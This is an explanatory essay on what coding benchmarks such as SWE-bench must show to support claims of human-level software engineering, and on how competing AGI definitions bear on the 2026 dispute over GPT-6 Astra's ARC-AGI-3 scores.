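# Testing for AGI-Level Capability: What a Benchmark Must Measure to Support a Claim of Human-Level Software Engineering

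## What a benchmark claim asserts and what construct validity requires

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare different systems. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of programming tasks, because a computer can check a program by running it. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) note in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish coding scores with a new model to show that it outperforms the previous one. Some readers go further and infer from such scores that the system does software engineering at human level, or even that it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ on how broad that range must be and what level of ability is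 required.

The claim that a system "does software engineering at human level" combines three assertions. The first is that the system can do software engineering, and that its good results do not come from luck or from having seen the answers. The second is that its ability covers the range of work "software engineering" ordinarily includes, such as working out what a client needs, designing a system, reviewing other people's code and keeping old code running. A system that only repairs small bugs has only part of this ability. An agent (a language model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a working loop) might repair Python libraries faster than any of their authors and still be unable to plan the replacement of a bank's payment system. The third assertion is that the system matches the level of some group of people, but "human level" leaves unspecified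 whether they are students, working professionals or the best engineers at a large firm.

A score is much narrower than a claim of human-level software engineering. It is the share of tasks on which one agent, under one set of conditions, met the acceptance rule.

### One SWE-bench task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later coding benchmarks follow. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers keep and discuss code. Each task pairs an *issue*, a written problem report or feature request, with the *pull request* that resolved it, a proposed code change submitted for review. The researchers started with about 93,000 pull requests and kept those that a maintainer, a developer with authority to accept or reject changes, had merged, and that both changed the project's test files and made at least one failing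 test pass. About 2.5 percent met these criteria.

One SWE-bench task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue reports that a Sphinx extension formats the heading "Other Parameters" incorrectly when a certain setting is on, and it includes the code that the reporter suspects is at fault. In the standard form of the task, the agent receives the issue text and a snapshot of the whole codebase from before the human fix. The average SWE-bench codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average issue has 195 words. The agent must return a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. It does not see the human fix or the tests that determine whether its patch passes.

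A scoring program then restores the snapshot, installs it, adds the tests from the human pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The result depends on two lists of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests failed on the old code and passed after the human fix, so they check whether the agent's patch fixes the problem. The *pass-to-pass* tests passed before and after the human fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent solves a task only if every test on both lists passes, and its pass rate is the share of tasks it solves.

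Jimenez and colleagues describe an attempt at the Sphinx task by SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for this kind of work. They showed it only the files that the human developer had edited. SWE-Llama changed the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on, so it failed a test that checks the output when the setting is off. The task counted as unsolved, with no partial credit for finding the right function.

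A task counts as solved when the model's patch passes tests that the project's developers wrote for their own purposes. Jimenez and colleagues warned that running tests is not enough to guarantee reliable code, because the models' patches were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones. Later researchers also found weaknesses in the tests.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in testing people long before anyone tested a language model. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, wrote up the hardest part in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and intelligence are both constructs.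 Psychologists cannot observe them directly, so they infer them from what people do.

Some uses of a test don't involve a construct. If the Sphinx project only wants to know how well an agent closes Sphinx issues, it can count how many the agent solves from a batch of past issues, because those issues are a sample of the work in question. But a test of general competence in software engineering needs construct validation, which Cronbach and Meehl consider necessary when no outside criterion or defined set of tasks adequately captures the quality the tester has in mind.

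Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct, which can't be observed directly, gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable events. They call this system of laws a *nomological network*. For competence in software engineering, a rough network might include the predictions that experienced engineers outscore beginners, that scores fall as a change spreads over more files, and that maintainers merge more of the code written by high scorers. When these predictions hold, they support the interpretation of the score. When they keep failing, the tester has to give up the interpretation or revise the construct. People who mean different things by the construct will also disagree about the evidence. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist restricts aggressiveness to open assault, while another extends it to repressed hostility. Software engineers who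 think of their job as closing tickets will similarly disagree with those who think of it as keeping a system healthy for ten years about what counts as evidence of competence.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. Many later authors use this definition, which Messick carried over from his 1989 work. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test. Whether SWE-bench is valid depends on what its scores are supposed to mean, since the same pass rate may be good evidence of skill at repairing Python libraries and poor evidence of anything wider. Validity is also a matter of degree, as Messick wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), and new findings can raise or lower it.

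Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this vocabulary into computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They use the term *measurement model* for the assumptions that link an unobservable construct to the observable properties used to infer it. They urge researchers to state those assumptions so that others can test them.

### Two ways a score can mislead

Messick names two threats to construct validity and holds that both are present in every assessment. One of them, *construct underrepresentation*, occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct. SWE-bench clearly has this problem if its pass rate is read as a measure of competence in software engineering as a whole, because the agent receives a problem that someone else has noticed and described, in a codebase that someone else has designed. Berndt and colleagues point out that an agent whose code passes a set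 of tests has shown that it can implement a described change, but not that it can understand requirements, design an architecture, review code or maintain an existing system.

*Construct-irrelevant variance* is the opposite fault, in which something other than the construct affects the scores. It can lower them. For example, a history test written in difficult prose gives poor readers low marks for history. SWE-bench had a similar problem in its first experiments, which required models to write patches in a strict format. Claude 2 produced a patch that the scoring program could apply on only 43 percent of the tasks, even after automatic formatting repairs, and it scored zero on the rest, however good the idea behind the patch. Some of those failures surely reflected a poor grasp of the code, but others reflected trouble with a file format that human engineers leave to their tools. Irrelevant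 variance can also raise scores, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. A model that saw the human fix during training has the same advantage.

What counts as irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined, and Messick calls the question "tricky and contentious". In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader construct "mathematical power". Reading a badly written issue and guessing what its author wanted is likewise irrelevant to a test of coding but central to a test of software engineering.

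### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence do most of the work in judging a coding benchmark.

- Content evidence shows that the tasks sample all the important parts of the ability, in sensible proportions.
- Convergent evidence shows that the scores rise and fall together with other measures of the same ability.
- Discriminant evidence shows that they go together less closely with measures of different abilities.
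- Predictive evidence shows that they forecast a later outcome that people care about, such as whether maintainers accept an agent's code.

Convergent evidence, meaning agreement between tests of the same concept, is easy to overrate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped by the concept each benchmark purports to measure. Among the 17 capability benchmarks, which covered four concepts such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings often agreed as closely across concepts as within them. Two reasoning tests may therefore agree without either measuring reasoning in particular, since a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept. The study excluded benchmarks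 that need more than a single exchange with the model, so its figures do not cover agents working in a repository. Still, defending a coding score by citing a second coding benchmark with the same format invites the objection that general ability or the shared format may explain the agreement.

Cronbach and Meehl discuss a sharper way to check a test's validity, which they take from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. The method is to coach pupils and see whether their schoolwork improves along with their test scores. If both improve, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores improve, it has little.

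In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models that other teams had trained further on records of agents resolving issues, in order to raise their SWE-bench scores. They had the models write a method from its description, finish a half-written method, and repair a corrupted one with the help of an error report. All three tasks used code from Django, a web framework that supplies 46 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500. The extra training brought limited gains or none. If it had improved general coding ability, it should have helped with these tasks, since the benchmark draws on Django more than any other codebase.

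The experiment tested fairly small open models without a harness, so its result does not transfer directly to the largest commercial systems. Shibaev and colleagues regard the across-the-board gains that developers report for those systems as better evidence of real improvement. The experiment does show that a SWE-bench score can rise without any improvement in related skills.

### From one score to the claim

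Evidence has to be organized into an argument to support a conclusion. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes that the tester write out this argument, including every inference and assumption that leads from a test-taker's responses to the conclusion, and then ask how plausible each one is. On Kane's approach, an interpretation is not valid if it is not clearly stated or if it rests on a doubtful inference.

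The argument for a coding benchmark has four inferences: from the observed work to a score, from that score to the expected score on similar tasks, from the expected score to performance on real work, and from performance on real work to the claim. To see what each inference needs, suppose an agent solves 400 of the 500 tasks (80 percent) in a benchmark built like SWE-bench, and its developer announces that it has reached human-level software engineering.

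The step from the observed work to the score assumes that the tests accept good patches and reject bad ones. Suppose experienced reviewers read all 500 patches. Among the 400 that passed, they find 40 with serious faults that no test covers. Among the 100 that failed, they find 10 that resolve the issue but fail a test for behavior not mentioned in the issue. The number of sound patches is then 400 − 40 + 10 = 370, or 74 percent.

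**From the score to similar tasks.** Even if we set the reviewers aside and take the 80 percent at face value, the 500 tasks represent a much larger population of possible tasks, and a different 500 would have given a somewhat different score. If the tasks were independent random draws, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval would be roughly 76.5 to 83.5 percent.

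The tasks are seldom independent, though. Suppose one project supplies 230 of the 500 tasks, the same share as Django in SWE-bench Verified. If the agent solves 207 of those (90 percent) and 193 of the other 270 (71 percent), it scores 80 percent overall. If that project supplied only a tenth of the tasks, the same success rates would give a score of about 73 percent. The usual error formula doesn't account for this difference, because it assumes that the benchmark has the right mix of tasks.

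**From similar tasks to real work.** Suppose a company gives the agent 50 requests from its own backlog and its engineers merge 20 of the results, or 40 percent. With so few cases the interval is wide, about 26 to 54 percent, but it is still far below the benchmark score of 80 percent. The requests may be vaguer than the issues in the benchmark, the code may have few tests, and the reviewers may insist on house conventions. The error was in inferring performance on this company's work from the benchmark's tasks, not in the benchmark itself.

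A claim of human-level performance requires a comparison with people. If professional engineers attempted the same 500 tasks from the same snapshots, also without seeing the tests, and solved 65 percent, the developer could say that the agent outperforms those engineers at resolving issues in this kind of project under those conditions. That would be a substantial result, but it wouldn't cover design, code review or any other work the benchmark doesn't test. The developer would have to test those as well or make a smaller claim.

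Strong support for one inference does not make up for weak support for another. A benchmark with 50,000 tasks would have almost no sampling error, but its size would not help show that a system could do equally well on the tasks in a company's backlog.

### What benchmark authors usually report

Benchmark papers rarely supply an argument this complete. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviewed the practice, starting from 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of the rest, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the ability the benchmark was intended to measure,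 the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Second readings of 46 papers gave a mean agreement of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions concerned something whose meaning is disputed. That leaves about 41 percent of all the papers with a definition that most people in the field would accept. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Only 53.4 percent offered any evidence of construct validity, even though Bean and colleagues accepted an author's statement that the design captures what users want. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 32.4 percent compared the results with a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people,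 which is needed to tell whether a score is at human level.

Code generation accounted for only 5.7 percent of the papers, and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Berndt and colleagues partly fill these gaps by examining nine coding benchmarks that appear in the published evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the time of the study in October 2026. One of the nine was described only in a blog post, which had too little information to analyse. Among the other eight, they found an explicit statement of the intended construct for only two and had to infer it from the tasks for the other six. Seven of the eight report a pass rate as a main measure. The study is preliminary, and Berndt and colleagues did not audit how the benchmark developers had validated their tests, so the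 count shows what the developers wrote about their constructs but not how well the tests measure them.

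## Choosing a definition of AGI that a test can apply

Unlike a coding benchmark, a claim that a system is AGI includes no tasks from which a reader can infer what it means, and people have used the term for different things since it first appeared. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud used it for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same name a few years after Gubrud for a book on machines with general abilities, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), and few people in his circle had heard of Gubrud's article.

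Legg used "AGI" to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote, points out that this wording leaves open which tasks and which people. A tester has to specify both, and also decide what to measure and what result counts as a pass.

### Definitions based on work

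OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, a tester would need a list of the work people do for pay, a weight for each kind of work, and results from people who do it. The result can depend on the weights. Suppose a system does best in highly paid jobs, so it outperforms people at work that earns 55 percent of wages but accounts for 40 percent of working hours. It would pass if the tester weighted work by wages but not by hours. The charter doesn't specify which to use, or whether to include physical work. Morris and colleagues suspect that physical work is excluded, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

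GDPval, a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, comes fairly close to testing whether a model meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. The firm Artificial Analysis ran Astra on its own version of the benchmark, and according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra ranked well below where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had. A ranking among models doesn't show whether any of them outperforms people, so these results leave open whether Astra meets the definition.

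Morris and colleagues object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They also object that the charter's wording seems to require deployment. A system that could do a notary's work would produce no economic value in a country that forbids it to. They recommend judging a system by what it could do, whether or not it is deployed. Legal restrictions would then not affect the result, but the tester would have to infer performance in whole jobs from performance on sample tasks, an inference that failed in the earlier example of the company backlog.

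The Turing-AGI Test, proposed by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, uses whole jobs. A judge gives the system an unfamiliar job that a person could do remotely, and the system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person would. The developer doesn't know the job in advance, so it can't train the system for that job. The test's weakness is that a judge can try only a few jobs, since each one takes days and needs a skilled person for comparison. If a system succeeded at nine jobs out of ten, the 95 percent interval for its success rate across all such jobs would run from about 55 percent to almost 100 percent, even if the judge had drawn the ten at random. In practice, judges would choose jobs that are easy to set up and score.

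### Rank among skilled adults

Morris and colleagues use several levels rather than a single threshold. They classify a system by its *performance*, meaning how it compares with people at a task, and its *generality*, meaning the range of tasks at which it performs that well. An "Emerging" system is equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the skill, so a tester would compare a system's English prose with that of fluent, literate adults and its code with that of people who can program.

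A system earns a general rating at a given level by reaching that level on most cognitive tasks, including tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The ability to do physical tasks adds to generality but isn't required. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" (the 50th percentile) best fits most earlier definitions, including Legg's, and that OpenAI's charter describes something closer to "Exceptional AGI" (the 99th percentile). Two people can therefore agree about everything a system can do but disagree about whether AGI exists, because they have different levels in mind.

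"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals, as of September 2023, as "Emerging AGI", with "Competent" performance on a few tasks such as short essays and simple code. It called these ratings approximate because an exact classification needs a standard set of tasks, which nobody had built. The lack of such a set is the main objection to the scheme. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 60 of 100 cognitive tasks would count as Competent. If a second tester removed 25 of those 60 as near-duplicates, the same system would match the median on only 35 of 75 tasks, or 47 percent, and drop to Emerging.

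### Definitions based on mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of tasks from psychology. It defines AGI as a system that "can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to divide cognition into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Psychologists built that model over more than a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well.

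The framework has ten domains:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each of the ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points, and only 100 percent counts as AGI. Testers assess the narrow abilities with tasks modelled on psychologists' tests for people, such as recalling the gist of a story or inferring an unstated rule from feedback.

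*A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-4, from 2023, at 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57 percent. On-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points out of 10 and mathematics from 4 to 10, but long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, stayed at zero. The paper's website gives no scores for later models, so these results can't support a claim that GPT-6 Astra meets the definition or that it falls short.

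The total score is easy to misread, because a system that learned nothing from one day to the next could still score 90 percent, which sounds close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues' pass rule excludes that reading, but it doesn't define what a score of 90 means. A deeper objection is that the domains in the model of cognition describe which abilities go together in people, and those abilities may not go together in machines. A person who passes a short arithmetic test probably has the related skills that the test skips, but a language model may not. The tester therefore needs separate evidence that the human groupings hold for language models.

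In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a cognitive framework that also splits intelligence into separate abilities. It adds human baselines, so testers compare a system's result on each ability with people's measured results instead of with an idea of what a well-educated adult can do. This produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses. To get a verdict from the profile, someone has to add a rule, such as requiring the system to reach the human median on every ability. Even then, passing wouldn't show that the system can combine the abilities over a week of work.

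### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills at new tasks. He rejects performance as the measure because a system can perform well as a result of the enormous amount of practice its developers gave it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

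A test of this definition needs tasks that neither people nor machines have practised, and it must measure how much experience each needs to master them. ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest benchmark, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. Before the launch, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by players who completed that level. Because this median excludes people who gave up, the baseline is probably harder to beat than the typical person's performance.

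ARC Prize acknowledges the main objection to ARC-AGI-3, that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. "Any skill a human can" covers nursing, litigation and carpentry, while the benchmark samples a narrow class of puzzles. The benchmark can therefore rule out a system that needs far more experience than people to solve such puzzles, but a system that solves them as efficiently as people do has passed only one of the very many tests that the definition implies.

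| Definition | Breadth | Human comparison group | Object measured | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", not specified further | Results of autonomous work | Outperforms people at most of the work |
| Turing-AGI Test | Unfamiliar jobs that a person could do remotely | Skilled people | Performance in a whole job | Does the job as well as the skilled person |
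| Levels of AGI ("Competent") | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones | Adults who have the relevant skill | Percentile on each task | At least the 50th percentile on most tasks |
| Ten cognitive domains | Ten domains of human cognition | A well-educated adult | Narrow mental abilities | 100 percent |
| Google DeepMind's cognitive framework | A range of cognitive abilities | People who supply the baselines | Result on each ability | None built in; the outcome is a profile |
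| Chollet's skill acquisition | Any skill a person can acquire | In ARC-AGI-3, members of the public | Experience needed to master something new | Human efficiency; no benchmark score is enough |

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the audience to the AGI era. A journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI. According to Huxiu, Brockman answered that the term no longer had any connection with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept for the company's mission. An earlier version of that agreement attached contractual consequences to AGI, but the two companies have since replaced that trigger with a fixed term. Live Science reports a more hesitant remark from the same day, in which Brockman predicted that people would one day date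 the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model.

Brockman went further in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying of AGI that he personally thought "we're there". In the same interview he praised Alan Turing for replacing the ill-defined question of machine intelligence with a test people could carry out, but he proposed no such test for AGI. A few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

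The strongest published evidence on their side came from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score depended on the harness. Astra scored at most 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also uses features that OpenAI designed to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort with this second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that this effectively amounts to human parity on the benchmark.

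OpenAI put the higher number in its announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the benchmark supports the lower one. Both numbers are real results, and the choice between them depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. People who play the games remember their earlier moves and thoughts without writing them down, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning may penalize it for a limit of the interface. But deciding what to record and using those notes later is arguably part of intelligence. ARC Prize takes this view, at least about AGI, and expects a future AGI to solve ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard conditions. Astra fell well short of that criterion.

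The higher score did not require a special harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a month earlier, in a dispute about GPT-5.6 Sol, Chollet accepted general settings that every user of a provider's API can switch on, but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The Provider Adapter score therefore indicates how well Astra could perform for a customer, while the Standard score allows a fair comparison with other companies' models.

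Selective reporting had a much smaller effect than the choice of harness. Live Science reported that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6 percent, while the published page gave 99.9. Those figures match the foundation's results for the "max" and "high" reasoning-effort settings, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the better of two runs. The change raised the reported score by 1.3 percentage points, while the gap between the two harnesses is 37 points. The effort setting mattered much more with the Standard harness, where Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent.

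The foundation refused to draw OpenAI's conclusion from either score. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, and it repeated the warning for Astra. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

AGI Society then checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. They include Turing's imitation game, the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, the Employment Test, which covers ordinary paid jobs, and a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. For some tests, including Turing's, the society found results only for earlier GPT models. It also declined to credit Astra with a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, because OpenAI attributed the proof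 to a more capable internal model and had used Astra only to formalize and verify it. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026), the society cautiously concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet justify calling Astra an AGI. That is weaker than a finding that Astra is not AGI, because many of the tests had not been run on Astra.

The research firm Forrester looked at the same model and called it an early form of competent AGI. Its analysts Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri judged it on learning, collaboration and tool building. They conceded that Astra retains what it learns only for a session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. A system that loses what it has learned after each session would fail the ten-domain definition on long-term memory alone.

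People who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing about any system that meets some of their definitions and not others, however capable it is. Such disagreements therefore don't show that AGI has not arrived. The Huxiu article claims they do, arguing that the debate would have stopped if a system had really crossed the threshold.

Newer claims have had the same problem. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no evidence in his post. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car yet drives itself in all conditions despite billions of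 hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his reply, along with readers who objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

How much LeCun's driving example matters depends on the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues don't require physical skills, so failing at driving doesn't count against a system under their definitions. The example may matter a lot under Chollet's definition, because it concerns how much experience a learner needs.

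### What a test can settle

Two recent papers suggest that more testing alone won't end these arguments. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the main definitions measure different quantities, so new evidence about a system's abilities doesn't make them converge. The paper takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychometric profiles or skill acquisition. It could not be judged under the economic definition because evidence that AI had replaced labor was missing. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and acknowledges that others still need to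 repeat the exercise.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a stronger conclusion by mathematics. Majumdar treats "agent *A* is AGI" as an incomplete statement, like "the train is late" without a timetable. To complete it, a speaker must supply a family of tasks 𝒯, a probability distribution μ that says how often each task comes up, a measure of performance Π, and a budget *B* of computing, time and tools. The agent's generality is then its expected performance on a task τ drawn from that distribution:

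G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ.

The value depends on μ, so no agent is general in itself. This includes humans, who do well at the tasks their lives have prepared them for but are worse than a pocket calculator at long division.

Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in μ can turn a system that meets the definition into one that doesn't. For example, suppose a pass-or-fail rule requires success on 95 percent of tasks, and an agent succeeds on 95.2 percent. If the tester moves 1 percent of the weight to tasks that the agent always fails, its rate becomes 0.99 × 95.2, or about 94.2 percent, and it fails. The rate has barely changed, so a tester who reports it with its margin of error mostly avoids the problem. The result is more troubling if "small" means that the new tasks resemble the old ones. Rewording every task slightly is then a small change, but an agent that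 depends on familiar wording might fail most of the reworded versions.

Majumdar's last result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly (approving only agents that have it) and completely (approving all of them). The argument resembles Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behavior.

This theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer, with certainty, for every possible agent. The same kind of theorem rules out a program that decides for every other program whether it contains a certain kind of bug, yet engineers still learn a great deal from testing software. A tester who draws tasks at random from a stated distribution can estimate one agent's success rate and say how uncertain the estimate is. Majumdar doesn't deny this, but objects to claims that a system is AGI when no tasks,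 distribution or budget are specified, and calls such claims undefined rather than false.

A limited definition of AGI is enough for many purposes if its user states both the definition and the purpose. Aguilera Briones asks what conditions a concept of AGI must meet to serve its purpose, and these purposes differ. Two companies that write AGI into a contract need a condition that a third party can certify and neither company can reinterpret. A government that wants to know when to prepare for mass unemployment needs a measure of paid work and has little use for puzzle scores. Aguilera Briones adds that readers should ask who wrote a definition, who profits from a particular verdict and who may revise the threshold. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the verdict on Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation chose its benchmark before the model came out and published the conditions of both tests, which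 makes its results easier to trust, though they measure something narrower.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, took the limited approach in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing in November 2026. For that article, he chose to define AGI as AI that is "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He noted that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which computer work is one task among many. He then tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on projects in several fields and judged it "almost" AGI. His verdict rests on a handful of projects and largely on his own judgement, but readers who disagree with it know what to test.

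### From software engineering to AGI

If a developer showed beyond reasonable doubt that its agent does software engineering as well as a typical professional, the implications for AGI would depend on the definition used.

Under OpenAI's charter, the developer would have covered one kind of valuable work and would still have most of the rest to cover. Morris and colleagues would rate the agent at least Competent in one field. They count simple coding as a narrow ability, and although professional software engineering is much broader, it still falls far short of covering most cognitive tasks.

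The ten-domain framework doesn't include software engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure the abilities of an educated adult and leave out specialized economic know-how, so a system could score 100 percent without professional skill in software. Success at software engineering would still be indirect evidence of reasoning and working memory, but it is weak evidence where tools can substitute for an ability. An agent that rereads its project notes every day might maintain a codebase for years without any long-term memory of its own. The same caution applies to a profile under Google DeepMind's framework.

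For Chollet, the result would mean little until the developer showed how much practice had gone into it. A better test, on his view, would give the agent an unfamiliar programming language and count the attempts it needed to become productive. Ng's test also requires an unfamiliar job, and software engineering is familiar to a model trained on large amounts of code.

Some people think human-level software engineering would be stronger evidence of AGI than these definitions allow. One reason they give is that the work draws on many abilities at once. An engineer who replaces an old billing system has to understand what the accountants want, learn undocumented code, plan months ahead and explain delays to a manager. It would be hard for an agent to do all this as well as a person without general reasoning. Marcus once included writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines in a list of five signs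 of AGI, but the list also included tasks such as understanding a novel and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues doubt that even all five together would be sufficient. The argument also requires a test that covers the whole job, and a benchmark that only has agents repair described bugs covers too little of it.

A different argument is that software can do other work, so an agent that can't perform a task directly may be able to write a program that does. ARC Prize observed this when it let Astra run code during some of its games, in a separate setup called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then one for the combat rules and one to model the moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. In a similar experiment, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, a task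 for which he knew of no public instructions. The model used the code of the keyboard's two companion apps to figure out how to change the lights and read the knob, then wrote six games.

The most ambitious version of this argument is that an agent able to build better AI systems may produce successors with the abilities it lacks. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports on TasteVal, a benchmark of eight tasks from AI development, such as preparing training data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the baseline set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. Partly because of this result, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark now thinks that AI capable of improving itself without people is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. But TasteVal measures how well a system runs experiments and interprets the results, not how well it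 chooses problems. The human baseline is also limited, since it covers only eight tasks, some with only two experts. And if a system can build a more general successor, that is a reason to expect AGI later, but it doesn't show that the system itself is AGI now.

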